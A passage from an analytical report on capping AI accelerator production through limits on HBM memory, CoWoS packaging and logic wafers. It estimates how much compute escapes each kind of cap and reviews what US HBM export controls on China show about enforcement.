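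LPDDR, the memory used in phones, offers a lot of capacity at low cost. Qualcomm's AI200, a card for running models, has 768 GB of it, enough to hold about 1.5 trillion weights at four bits each. Qualcomm lists 43 TB of memory for a 140 kW rack, which works out to 56 cards.

Qualcomm (2025) announced that HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, would install 200 MW of its systems starting in 2026. If all of them were AI200 racks, that would be about 1,400 racks and 80,000 cards. The cards would carry 61 million GB of LPDDR, equal to 3 percent of the HBM that the four big designers used in 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes a much smaller delivery of 1,024 AI100s, a chip that Qualcomm unveiled in 2019.

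Intel's Crescent Island is not yet on sale. The largest version has 32 Xe3P cores and 480 GB of LPDDR5X memory (HotHardware, *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X*), while the reference card has 160 GB and uses 350 W (TweakTown, *Intel 'Crescent Island' GPUs set to have up to 480 GB LPDDR5X*, 2026). Intel intends the chip only for running models. The company planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026 and start sales in 2027, and had published no benchmarks when TechSpot (2026) reported on the chip.

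An HBM cap would make all these designs more attractive. Besides making HBM scarce, it would lower the price of the alternatives, because memory makers would move wafers to ordinary DRAM.

### HBM packages made without CoWoS

Intel's EMIB process joins dies with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of an interposer. The newest version, EMIB-T, also sends power up through the bridges, which helps keep fast memory stable. Kwon (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, reports that Intel has tested HBM from all three big makers for its largest package and has begun initial production for a first customer. Intel plans to expand in 2027.

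A cap on interposer area would count an EMIB package as zero. The law could instead count the combined area of the processor dies and HBM stacks in each package. This would change little for CoWoS, where these dies and stacks already cover most of the interposer (about 90 percent in a B200). Counting every processor die would also include those stacked on top of each other.

Intel already describes its packages this way. The "nine reticles" it quotes for its largest package is the combined area of the chips, while TSMC uses reticles to measure the interposer, as GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) points out. Nine reticles is about 7,700 mm², or three B200s' worth of silicon.

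Google is the most important customer to move. It has used CoWoS since its third generation of TPUs, but in July it was reportedly planning to use EMIB-T for a future chip called Humufish (TechNews, *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本*, 2026). By late August, Liu (2026), in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*, described Google's adoption of EMIB as confirmed. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, gives the figure of three million TPUs for 2028 and calls EMIB the only credible second source while CoWoS is sold out through 2027.

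If each of those TPUs were only as fast as today's Ironwood, together they would equal about 7 million H100s. The HBM used in 2025 was enough for B300s equal to about 16.6 million H100s. One customer at one packaging company could therefore add uncounted computing power equal to more than 40 percent of what a cap on CoWoS at the 2025 level would allow.

Microsoft has also become an EMIB customer, under an agreement that Intel (2026) announced in November. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, calls it the first company to commit publicly to EMIB. According to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure*, the agreement covers chips that Microsoft designs for its own data centres but does not specify which ones. According to Wedelek (2026), in *Coraz więcej klientów interesuje się technologią EMIB*, Nvidia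 is considering EMIB for Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

Outside packaging companies use processes closer to CoWoS. TrendForce reported 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at these companies for 2026, which would be 26 to 33 percent of the total when added to TSMC's capacity. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected "CoWoS-like" lines to make up 28 percent of world capacity in 2026, or about 368,000 wafers for the year. It listed Nvidia among Amkor's customers, and its total also includes Chinese lines.

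These figures may overstate how many accelerators the companies can package without TSMC. For example, ASE's subsidiary SPIL does some of the last step of CoWoS, mounting interposers on which TSMC has already placed dies and memory. A regulator would need to know which lines can place dies and memory on an interposer and which only do the last step.

Samsung's equivalent of TSMC's CoWoS is I-Cube, which uses either a full silicon interposer or small bridges. Samsung has fewer large accelerator customers than TSMC, but it can make the processor dies, the HBM and the finished package itself, and a cap on CoWoS would not count any of them.

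### How hard each stage is to duplicate

| Stage | Hardest part to get | Example of cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | A high yield on large packages | $2.7 billion for equipment at Intel's site in Penang | Under a year to add machines, one to two years for a plant in an existing building |
| HBM, for a company that already makes DRAM | Skill in making and stacking very thin dies | $3.87 billion for SK Hynix's planned plant in Indiana | Under a year to add machines, about four years for the Indiana plant |
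| Leading-edge logic | Process knowledge and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | More than $65 billion for TSMC's first three fabs in Arizona | More than four years for the first fab |

The costs are for different amounts of output, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The $2.7 billion that Kwon reports for Intel covers equipment and automation over two years but not the building, which is almost complete. The Indiana plant will stack and package HBM using DRAM wafers from elsewhere. A newcomer would also need a DRAM fab and the ability to make modern DRAM.

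Packaging is the easiest stage to duplicate. Its wiring is much coarser than a modern processor's, so it does not need EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A packaging plant can also reuse an old building. In August 2024, TSMC bought the display factory that became AP8, and TrendForce expected small-scale production there about 16 months after the purchase.

Even a fairly small plant could matter. Packaging a tenth of the accelerators that the four big designers made in 2025 would take about 4,700 CoWoS wafers a month, less than 4 percent of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026. The same accelerators would need only about 3,200 logic wafers a month, but making those wafers requires a process that only a few firms have mastered. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, and considers a simpler way of making AI chips unlikely in the near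 term.

### Whether packaging is narrow only by custom

These comparisons suggest that TSMC's hold on packaging is partly industry habit. TSMC makes the processor dies, so designers find it convenient to have TSMC package them too. Several other firms have the machines and the basic skills. Intel has shipped more than 150 million products using its earlier packaging methods, according to Kwon. When the CoWoS shortage persisted, Google and Microsoft turned to Intel.

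However, packaging large accelerators takes much more than owning the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten found no alternative to CoWoS with comparable scale or yield. Intel's biggest package is 120 mm on each side, and GeekRadar notes that a substrate this large can bend as it heats and cools, pulling tiny contacts out of line. Intel has not disclosed what share of these packages work. It told Kwon's publication and other media only that substrate yield was ahead of its year-end target.

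Yield matters because a failed package wastes the memory and processor dies inside it. Wedelek cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that packaging a chip like Rubin costs $900 to $1,000 with CoWoS and a few hundred dollars with EMIB, a saving of perhaps $600. At mid-2026 prices, the package would contain about $10,000 of HBM and $1,000 of processor dies. If 98 percent of CoWoS packages work, at least 93 percent of EMIB packages would have to work for EMIB to remain cheaper.

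This is a good reason for designers to stay with TSMC today, but it would not stop them from leaving under a CoWoS cap, because their alternative to EMIB would then be making no extra accelerators. Even at a yield of 60 percent, each working package would use up only about $18,000 of memory and dies, and leading accelerators reportedly sell for $30,000 or more. Poor yields would therefore reduce the number of accelerators that escape the cap, but not to zero. They would matter more under an HBM cap, because every failed package would waste memory that had already counted toward the cap.

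The argument from custom is therefore mostly right about TSMC's CoWoS, but it does not apply to HBM. Designers have needed more memory chips for years, and prices have been very high, yet only three companies make HBM in large volumes.

### The size of the leak today

Power use allows a rough comparison between accelerators with and without HBM. If a B300 and its share of the rack use about 2 kW, the 7.3 million B300s that 2025's HBM could have supplied would need about 14.6 GW. The largest known orders for HBM-free systems are HUMAIN's order for 200 MW and OpenAI's $20 billion agreement with Cerebras for 750 MW, which *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) describes. Together they equal 6.5 percent of the 14.6 GW, or about 2 percent a year if delivery takes three years.

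Comparing revenue gives a lower figure. Cerebras expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Huang projected that Nvidia's sales of Blackwell and Rubin systems would total $1 trillion by 2027. If that total covers three years, Cerebras's expected revenue is about 0.3 percent of Nvidia's average yearly sales of those systems.

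Cerebras's revenue share probably understates how much it builds, because a machine that it keeps and rents out earns back its cost over several years. Cloud and other services brought in two-thirds of its revenue in the third quarter, while hardware sales fell to $69 million from $97 million a year earlier. Even tripling the revenue share gives only about 0.9 percent, though the share may rise quickly. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports that Microsoft has also become a customer.

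Nvidia has not published how many Groq 3 chips it will ship. If each chip had half an H100's speed, and one rack of 256 accompanied every 20 racks of 72 Rubins, the Groq chips would add about 2 percent to the Rubins' computing power. Both assumptions are guesses. The effect on the whole of 2026 is probably smaller, because Groq 3 shipments were due to begin only in the second half of the year.

Adding these up gives the estimate of 1 to 3 percent for 2026. The estimate leaves out workstation and gaming cards, because nobody knows how many do AI work. Every million cards like the RTX PRO 6000 would add computing power equal to about 3 percent of the 2025 total. These cards could easily account for a larger share than all the specialised chips.

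### How a binding cap would raise it

A cap would increase uncounted accelerators' share of computing power even if nobody changed a design. If they provide 2 percent and the cap halves the rest, their share rises to about 4 percent. The larger effect would come from producers using the inputs freed by the cap to make more uncounted accelerators.

If an HBM cap had halved accelerator output in 2025, TSMC would have had about 190,000 spare 5 nm wafers. Each wafer has room for about 70 of the dies used in the RTX PRO 6000, so if 60 percent of them worked, Nvidia could have made about 8 million extra cards. Their combined speed would have equaled that of 4.1 million H100s, about half of the 8.3 million that the cap would have removed. They would also have replaced about half of the lost memory bandwidth.

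The cards would need about 770 million GB of graphics memory. Memory makers would have stopped making about a billion GB of HBM, which would free more than enough DRAM wafers to supply it. The die is already in production, so Nvidia would not have to design anything and the extra cards could arrive within months.

In practice the leak would be smaller. Phone makers would buy some of the spare wafers, and many AI companies would rather pay more for an H100 than connect large numbers of slower cards. The cards would also help much less with training than their speed suggests. But a designer with two or three years to prepare could build a better HBM-free accelerator, with faster links between chips.

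The next table extends the same exercise to the other caps. The last column is a ceiling, not a forecast.

| Cap | Share of AI computing power missed at present | Possible share if the cap halves counted output |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's CoWoS | About 8% in 2025, probably more in 2026 | One half |
| HBM, or every package that contains it | 1–3% in 2026, plus workstation and gaming cards | One third |
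| 3 nm and 5 nm logic wafers at every foundry | Small outside China | One fifth |

Outside companies could replace all the CoWoS capacity that a cap removed. Their 50,000 wafers a month would come to 600,000 a year, more than the 560,000 that the four big designers used at TSMC in 2025. Designers could still buy all the dies and HBM they wanted, so they would lose little except the time needed to move a product to a new packaging process.

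For logic wafers, the ceiling assumes that designers replace every lost wafer with one from an older 7 nm process. A 7 nm wafer of A100s provides about 19 PFLOP/s, and a wafer of B200s about 72. Making up all the lost computing power would therefore take nearly four old wafers for each new one, and the older chips would use far more electricity for the same work. Logic wafers are thus the least leaky of the three, provided inspectors can tell which wafers are for AI.

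None of these ways around the count has to be secret. Nvidia could not hide 8 million graphics cards, and it would have no reason to if the law did not cover them. A regulator would see uncounted production growing, but could do nothing until governments changed the definition.

### Testing a definition by function

A law could avoid naming any process or company and describe what the product does. The table tests four possible definitions against current designs:

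| Design | "CoWoS" | Processor and HBM on a shared layer of fine wiring | Any processor connected directly to HBM | The same, plus any processor above a set speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin on CoWoS | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Similar package from Amkor or ASE | Escapes | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| TPU on EMIB | Escapes | Escapes | Counts | Counts |
| Processor with SPHBM4 on an ordinary substrate | Escapes | Escapes | Counts | Counts |
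| Groq 3, Cerebras, AI200 or workstation card | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Counts if fast enough |

A definition based on a shared layer of wiring is too narrow because it would miss chips packaged with Intel's EMIB, which has no such layer. A better definition is "any processor connected directly to HBM", whether or not the two share a package. If the definition required a shared package, a designer could avoid the count by putting the memory in a separate package right next to the processor.

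This wording closes the packaging gap on paper, but inspectors would need access to Intel's site in Malaysia and to plants run by ASE, Amkor and Samsung, as well as TSMC's. The memory balance would help them find plants they did not know about. Inspectors who enforced a cap on CoWoS alone and saw only TSMC's records would not have that help.

Only the last definition covers accelerators without HBM. The minimum charge for low-memory designs would extend to them easily, at one gigabyte for every 12.5 TFLOP/s. An RTX PRO 6000, which has no HBM, would count as 40 GB. A Cerebras wafer would count as nearly 5,000 GB if it were about as fast as a wafer of H100 dies.

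These chips are hard to count at the packaging stage because they go through the many ordinary plants that also package processors for phones, cars and computers. Inspectors would have to count them at the logic fab or the final chip test instead, so this part of the cap would have the same labelling problem as a cap on logic wafers. The US foundry rule offers a starting point, because its presumption also applies to chips without HBM.

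Gaming cards are the hardest case. The largest ones use the same die as the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, so a speed threshold low enough to cover that card would probably cover them too. Exempting gaming cards would let AI companies buy them, but counting them would make gamers compete with AI companies for the same allowance. A separate yearly limit on gaming cards, set near past sales, would keep the number of exempt cards from growing without making inspectors check how each buyer uses them.

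The speed threshold also needs a rule for groups of chips. One Groq 3 might fall below it, but a rack of 256 clearly should not. Nvidia sells the chips in complete racks, so the law could apply the threshold to the largest system the maker sells or supports as a unit. Buyers could still connect weaker chips themselves, though over the same slow links that limit workstation cards.

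## What US controls on memory exports to China show

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of every type of HBM then in production. This is the closest thing so far to a test of limiting AI chips through their memory. The controls took about a year to have much effect, because Chinese companies had already bought some 13 million stacks. Since then, memory seems to have limited Chinese accelerator output more than processor dies or packaging have. But China is building its own HBM supply, which by 2028 could equal about a tenth of what the four big American chip designers used in 2025.

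### How the controls differ from a cap

The export controls limit only who can buy HBM, while a production cap would limit how much the world makes. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could sell the same stacks to other customers, so the controls mostly moved memory from Chinese accelerators to American ones and probably had little effect on world production.

China also never agreed to the controls, so it had no reason to declare its stockpiles or hold back its own memory industry. No inspector counted memory stacks when they left the exporter or when they arrived in China. Nearly everything known about the results comes from analysts, anonymous sources and companies' own announcements.

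A global cap would be easier to enforce than export controls in one way, because it would count each stack when it left the factory, even if a stack sold legally to one country later ended up in another. It would be harder to enforce in another way. While HBM is scarce, a memory maker that obeys the export controls can still sell everything it makes, but under a cap it would lose every sale above the limit. The makers' behaviour since 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave under a cap.

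### The stockpile

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. The US government had been signalling for nine months that controls were coming. The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in that last month. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win much business from Western accelerator designers.

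Another figure, 13 million stacks, also appears in accounts of the stockpile. The two are compatible:

| Source of the memory | Patel and colleagues | Grunewald and Akula |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, between announcement and enforcement | 7 million | 7 million |
| Samsung, at other times | 4.4 million | 6 million |
| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 million | None listed |
| **Total** | **13 million** | **13 million** |

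Grunewald and Akula attribute the whole amount to Samsung. They probably started from the same total, since they also give the same estimate of how many Ascend 910C accelerators Huawei could build with it, about 1.6 million. The two totals should therefore not count as independent estimates.

The last month's purchases alone were enough for 875,000 of these accelerators, which carry eight stacks each. That is more than all the Ascends Huawei was expected to make in 2025.

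A material balance, the method that would check a cap, also gives a rough idea of where the memory went. Patel and colleagues put Ascend output at 507,000 units in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and expected 805,000 in 2025. The table treats all of the 2024 output as 910Bs and assumes that the 910B, which has one processor die, uses half as much memory as the two-die 910C.

| Accelerators | Number | Stacks each | Stacks used |
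|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, 2024 | 507,000 | 4 | 2.0 million |
| 910B, 2025 | 152,000 | 4 | 0.6 million |
| 910C, 2025 | 653,000 | 8 | 5.2 million |
| **Total** | | | **7.9 million** |

About 5 million stacks, or 40 percent, are missing from this balance, although Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Packaging losses could explain most of the gap. If only 70 percent of packages work, as Grunewald and Akula assume, these accelerators would have used up 11.2 million stacks. Baidu and other Chinese chip designers could have taken the rest. The stockpile may also have been smaller than estimated, or some of it may still have been in warehouses in 2026. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the companies' stock and scrap records.

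After the rule took effect, some HBM reportedly still reached China inside low-performance packages, which the rule did not restrict. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought this had stopped. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) believed that Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM in June 2026. No public estimate of the quantity seems reliable enough to add to the balance.

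### Memory becomes the limit

Huawei depended on foreign suppliers for processor dies as well as memory. Despite US controls, it obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs. The stockpiled memory could supply a similar number, 1.6 million.

China could replace its stockpiled logic dies more easily than its stockpiled memory. SMIC, China's leading foundry, struggled at first to make Ascend dies, and Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies, so export controls on logic were somewhat effective for a while. But Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025, using a 7 nm-class process with poor yields. They estimated that it would make dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs that year, more than Huawei had memory for.

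Their estimates of Ascend output, with and without the memory limit, were:

| Year | Expected output | If every available die had memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 805,000 | 1,175,000 |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | More than 5 million |

The 2026 forecast assumed that Huawei would get no more foreign HBM and would have to rely on about 2 million stacks from CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough for 250,000 accelerators.

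China's requests support the idea that memory was the problem. In trade talks in 2025, it asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

### What happened in 2026

Huawei's 2026 accelerator output seems to have exceeded that forecast. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance portal, cites a broker's note saying that the new Ascend 950PR was in volume production with a full-year target of about 750,000. The source is weak, and production may fall short of the target, but even half that number would exceed the forecast, and any 910Cs made that year would add to the total.

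The forecast was for a different chip, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Huawei divided the 950 series into two models. The 950PR processes users' prompts, where computing speed is usually the bottleneck, while the 950DT trains models and generates answers. A company short of fast memory would naturally build more chips like the 950PR, and designers could be expected to respond to an HBM cap in the same way.

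Huawei's figure for deployed systems suggests a minimum for output of the older chip, the 910C. Huawei said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each holds 384 accelerators, like the CloudMatrix 384 system, that is at least 384,000 chips. Huawei also sells the 910C on separate boards, so this total is compatible with the estimate of 653,000 for 2025 but does not confirm it.

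Demand was still well ahead of supply. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei brought forward its schedule for new chips at the same event but admitted that it could not make enough. According to the broker's note, production capacity rather than demand was holding back the 950DT.

Rising chip prices suggest that memory is a large part of the problem. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) found that Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The price of Huawei's old 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, raised its quotes for a coming chip by 20 to 30 percent.

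HBM was short everywhere in 2026, so the gap between Chinese and foreign prices is better evidence that the controls were working than higher prices alone. Reuters' sources said that Chinese companies buying through unofficial channels typically paid several times as much as buyers elsewhere. Some foreign memory still reached China, but the controls seem to have made it scarce and very expensive there.

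### CXMT's output

CXMT is a large company that makes very little HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 DRAM wafers a month for HBM. They expect this to grow twentyfold in three years:

| End of year | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM wafers a month | HBM stacks made during the year | Share of the four designers' HBM in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
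| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | | |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 3.3 million | 2.5% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 8.1 million | 6% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 14.8 million | 11% |

The last two columns are rough calculations from their wafer figures, based on steady growth within each year, 520 dies per wafer, and eight dies and 16 GB per stack. The calculations also use the yields that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's 8-high HBM3, with about 35 percent of the dies working and 70 percent of the stacks surviving assembly. At those yields, about a quarter of the dies end up in a working stack.

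Output depends as much on yield as on the number of wafers. If CXMT could raise its yield from a quarter to 70 percent, the 2028 wafers would make about 42 million stacks, and the share in the last column would rise to nearly a third.

The 3.3 million stacks for 2026 fall between two earlier projections. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis projected about 2 million. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula projected 7 million "dies" from all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. That accelerator count works only if "dies" means stacks, because 7 million stacks, at eight per accelerator and a 70 percent packaging yield, would supply about 610,000 accelerators. Seven million single dies would fill fewer than 900,000 8-high stacks.

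All three figures may turn out too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet. CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E by August, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, but these may have been mostly customer samples. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) said in October that limited production would begin within two months. Its sources put the yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One said the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

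CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and a much higher profit margin. About 99 percent of its revenue in 2025 came from ordinary memory, and the prospectus for its share sale does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect HBM production to grow mainly because the Chinese government will push for it.

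### Huawei's own memory

Huawei has announced two kinds of HBM of its own, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but has not said who makes them or where. Meeting a target of 750,000 accelerators would take a lot of memory, and no Chinese company is known to make HBM in volume. The memory could come from leftover foreign stock, recent foreign purchases, a Chinese plant that outsiders have not identified, or a mixture. Inspectors enforcing a cap would need to know the source.

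Some evidence suggests that Huawei's domestic supply of HBM is not enough. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report that Huawei asked some customers to supply their own HBM and said its next flagship chip would run largely on Korean memory.

*Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei is also working on a custom design with a 4,096-bit interface, twice as wide as HBM4's, and will present it at a chip conference in February 2027. The stack has only five layers, joined by hybrid bonding. At HBM4's usual speed of 8 Gb/s per connection, one stack would provide about 4,100 GB/s, but it would hold much less data than a 12-high stack. A cap on plain gigabytes would therefore undercount it, just as it favours short HBM4 stacks. The US definition of HBM should still cover the design.

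Mass production is much harder than describing a technique in a conference paper, though, and a newcomer would be unlikely to use hybrid bonding in large volumes at a good yield straight away.

### Chinese packaging lines

Packaging has attracted much less attention than memory, probably because it has caused China fewer problems. Nobody seems to have published the total capacity of Chinese lines that can join processors to HBM, but the Ascend estimates imply a minimum. If a 910C needs about as much interposer as a B200, and a 910B half as much, the 805,000 accelerators of 2025 would have needed about 46,000 wafers of interposers. If only 70 percent of packages worked, they would have needed about 65,000 wafers, or 5,400 a month.

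That is about a tenth of TSMC's average CoWoS capacity in 2025. If Chinese companies did this work themselves, they already had enough packaging capacity to matter under a cap, and none of it would appear in TSMC's records.

Chinese packaging companies are also taking on part of the memory work. Patel and colleagues say JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make vertical connections and stack dies from CXMT's wafers, which the Korean makers and Micron do themselves. Wang and colleagues consider stacking a serious obstacle for CXMT but think its packaging partners should have an easier time with their part, since export controls restrict them less. Consistent with this, they assume that CXMT loses about two-thirds of its dies before stacking and under a third of its stacks afterwards.

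If an outside company finishes the stacks, inspectors would have to count finished gigabytes at its plant as well as at CXMT's. They could also compare the two companies' records.

### Did the controls work?

Patel and colleagues argue that they did. If their figures are right, the memory shortage kept Huawei from making about 370,000 accelerators in 2025 and would keep it from making well over 4 million in 2026. They also point out that American companies would face almost no competition in China once the foreign HBM ran out.

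The estimate for 2026 is probably much too high. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million 16 GB stacks, or 640 million GB. This is about 30 percent of the HBM the four big designers used in 2025. Even without export controls, Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia and Google for this memory during a worldwide shortage. The lower figure for 2025 is more believable, because the missing memory was only about 3 million stacks and Samsung had shown it could supply more than that.

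The opposite view is that the controls pushed China to build a rival industry sooner. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) described a shift towards domestic accelerators as Beijing pressed for self-reliance. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports that some analysts expect Chinese designers to reach that share. Larger sales give those designers money and experience, and a guaranteed customer makes it less risky for CXMT to invest in HBM.

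But Chinese designers can have a large market share without a large output, because their share rises if Nvidia's sales in China fall, even if they make no more chips than before. Part of the effort also began before the rule could have caused it. CXMT started developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to Reuters, and Patel and colleagues note that China's drive for its own chips predates US export controls.

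A year after the rule, CXMT was still using only 2 percent of its wafers for HBM. So far, the evidence that the controls reduced output is stronger than the evidence that they sped up substitution. That could change, because CXMT plans most of its HBM growth for 2027 and 2028. If it meets those plans, the controls will have delayed its HBM production by perhaps two or three years, and some of that capacity might not have existed without them.

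### Applying this to a cap

A treaty would take years of public negotiation, so producers would have far more warning than the nine months Chinese companies had. However, the world as a whole cannot stockpile the way China did, by buying stacks that Samsung already had the capacity to make. Under a global cap, the total stockpile could never exceed what all the factories had produced, and while they are running at full capacity, a warning would add little memory in the first few months.

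The greater danger is that makers would build new production lines before the cap began, especially if each company's share depended on its recent output. Using a baseline year from before the talks would remove the incentive to raise output for a larger share. Governments could also subtract unusually large stocks from the first year's allowance. China's 13 million stacks, at 16 GB each, came to about 210 million GB. Under a cap of 2.1 billion GB, subtracting a stockpile that size would reduce the first year's allowance by a tenth.

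**Raw and packaged memory.** The US rule was stricter on bare stacks, which gave buyers a reason to prefer packaged ones. A production cap that counts every stack at its final test avoids creating this incentive. An agreement that also limits trade has to count the memory inside finished accelerators. That would be a large quantity if the United States licensed many H200s for China, since about 380,000 of them would contain as much HBM as CXMT might make in all of 2026. Grunewald and Akula also note that the H200 gives Chinese companies better memory bandwidth than domestic chips can.

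A cap on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron alone would miss only a few percent of HBM today. By 2028, the HBM it misses could equal 11 percent of a cap set at the 2025 level, or 22 percent of a cap set at half that level, even if the yield at China's CXMT never improved. The cap might speed this up by making ordinary memory cheaper, which would make HBM look more profitable to CXMT by comparison.

Limits on equipment could slow a country that stayed outside the agreement. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT has probably stockpiled enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027 but will then have trouble expanding. They also point out that the 2024 controls left out the machines for hybrid bonding, the method used in Huawei's new design. But equipment limits work slowly, and China would have no reason to accept them while outside the agreement. Including China in the cap from the start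 would be much more reliable, with inspectors at CXMT, its packaging partners and whichever plant makes Huawei's memory.
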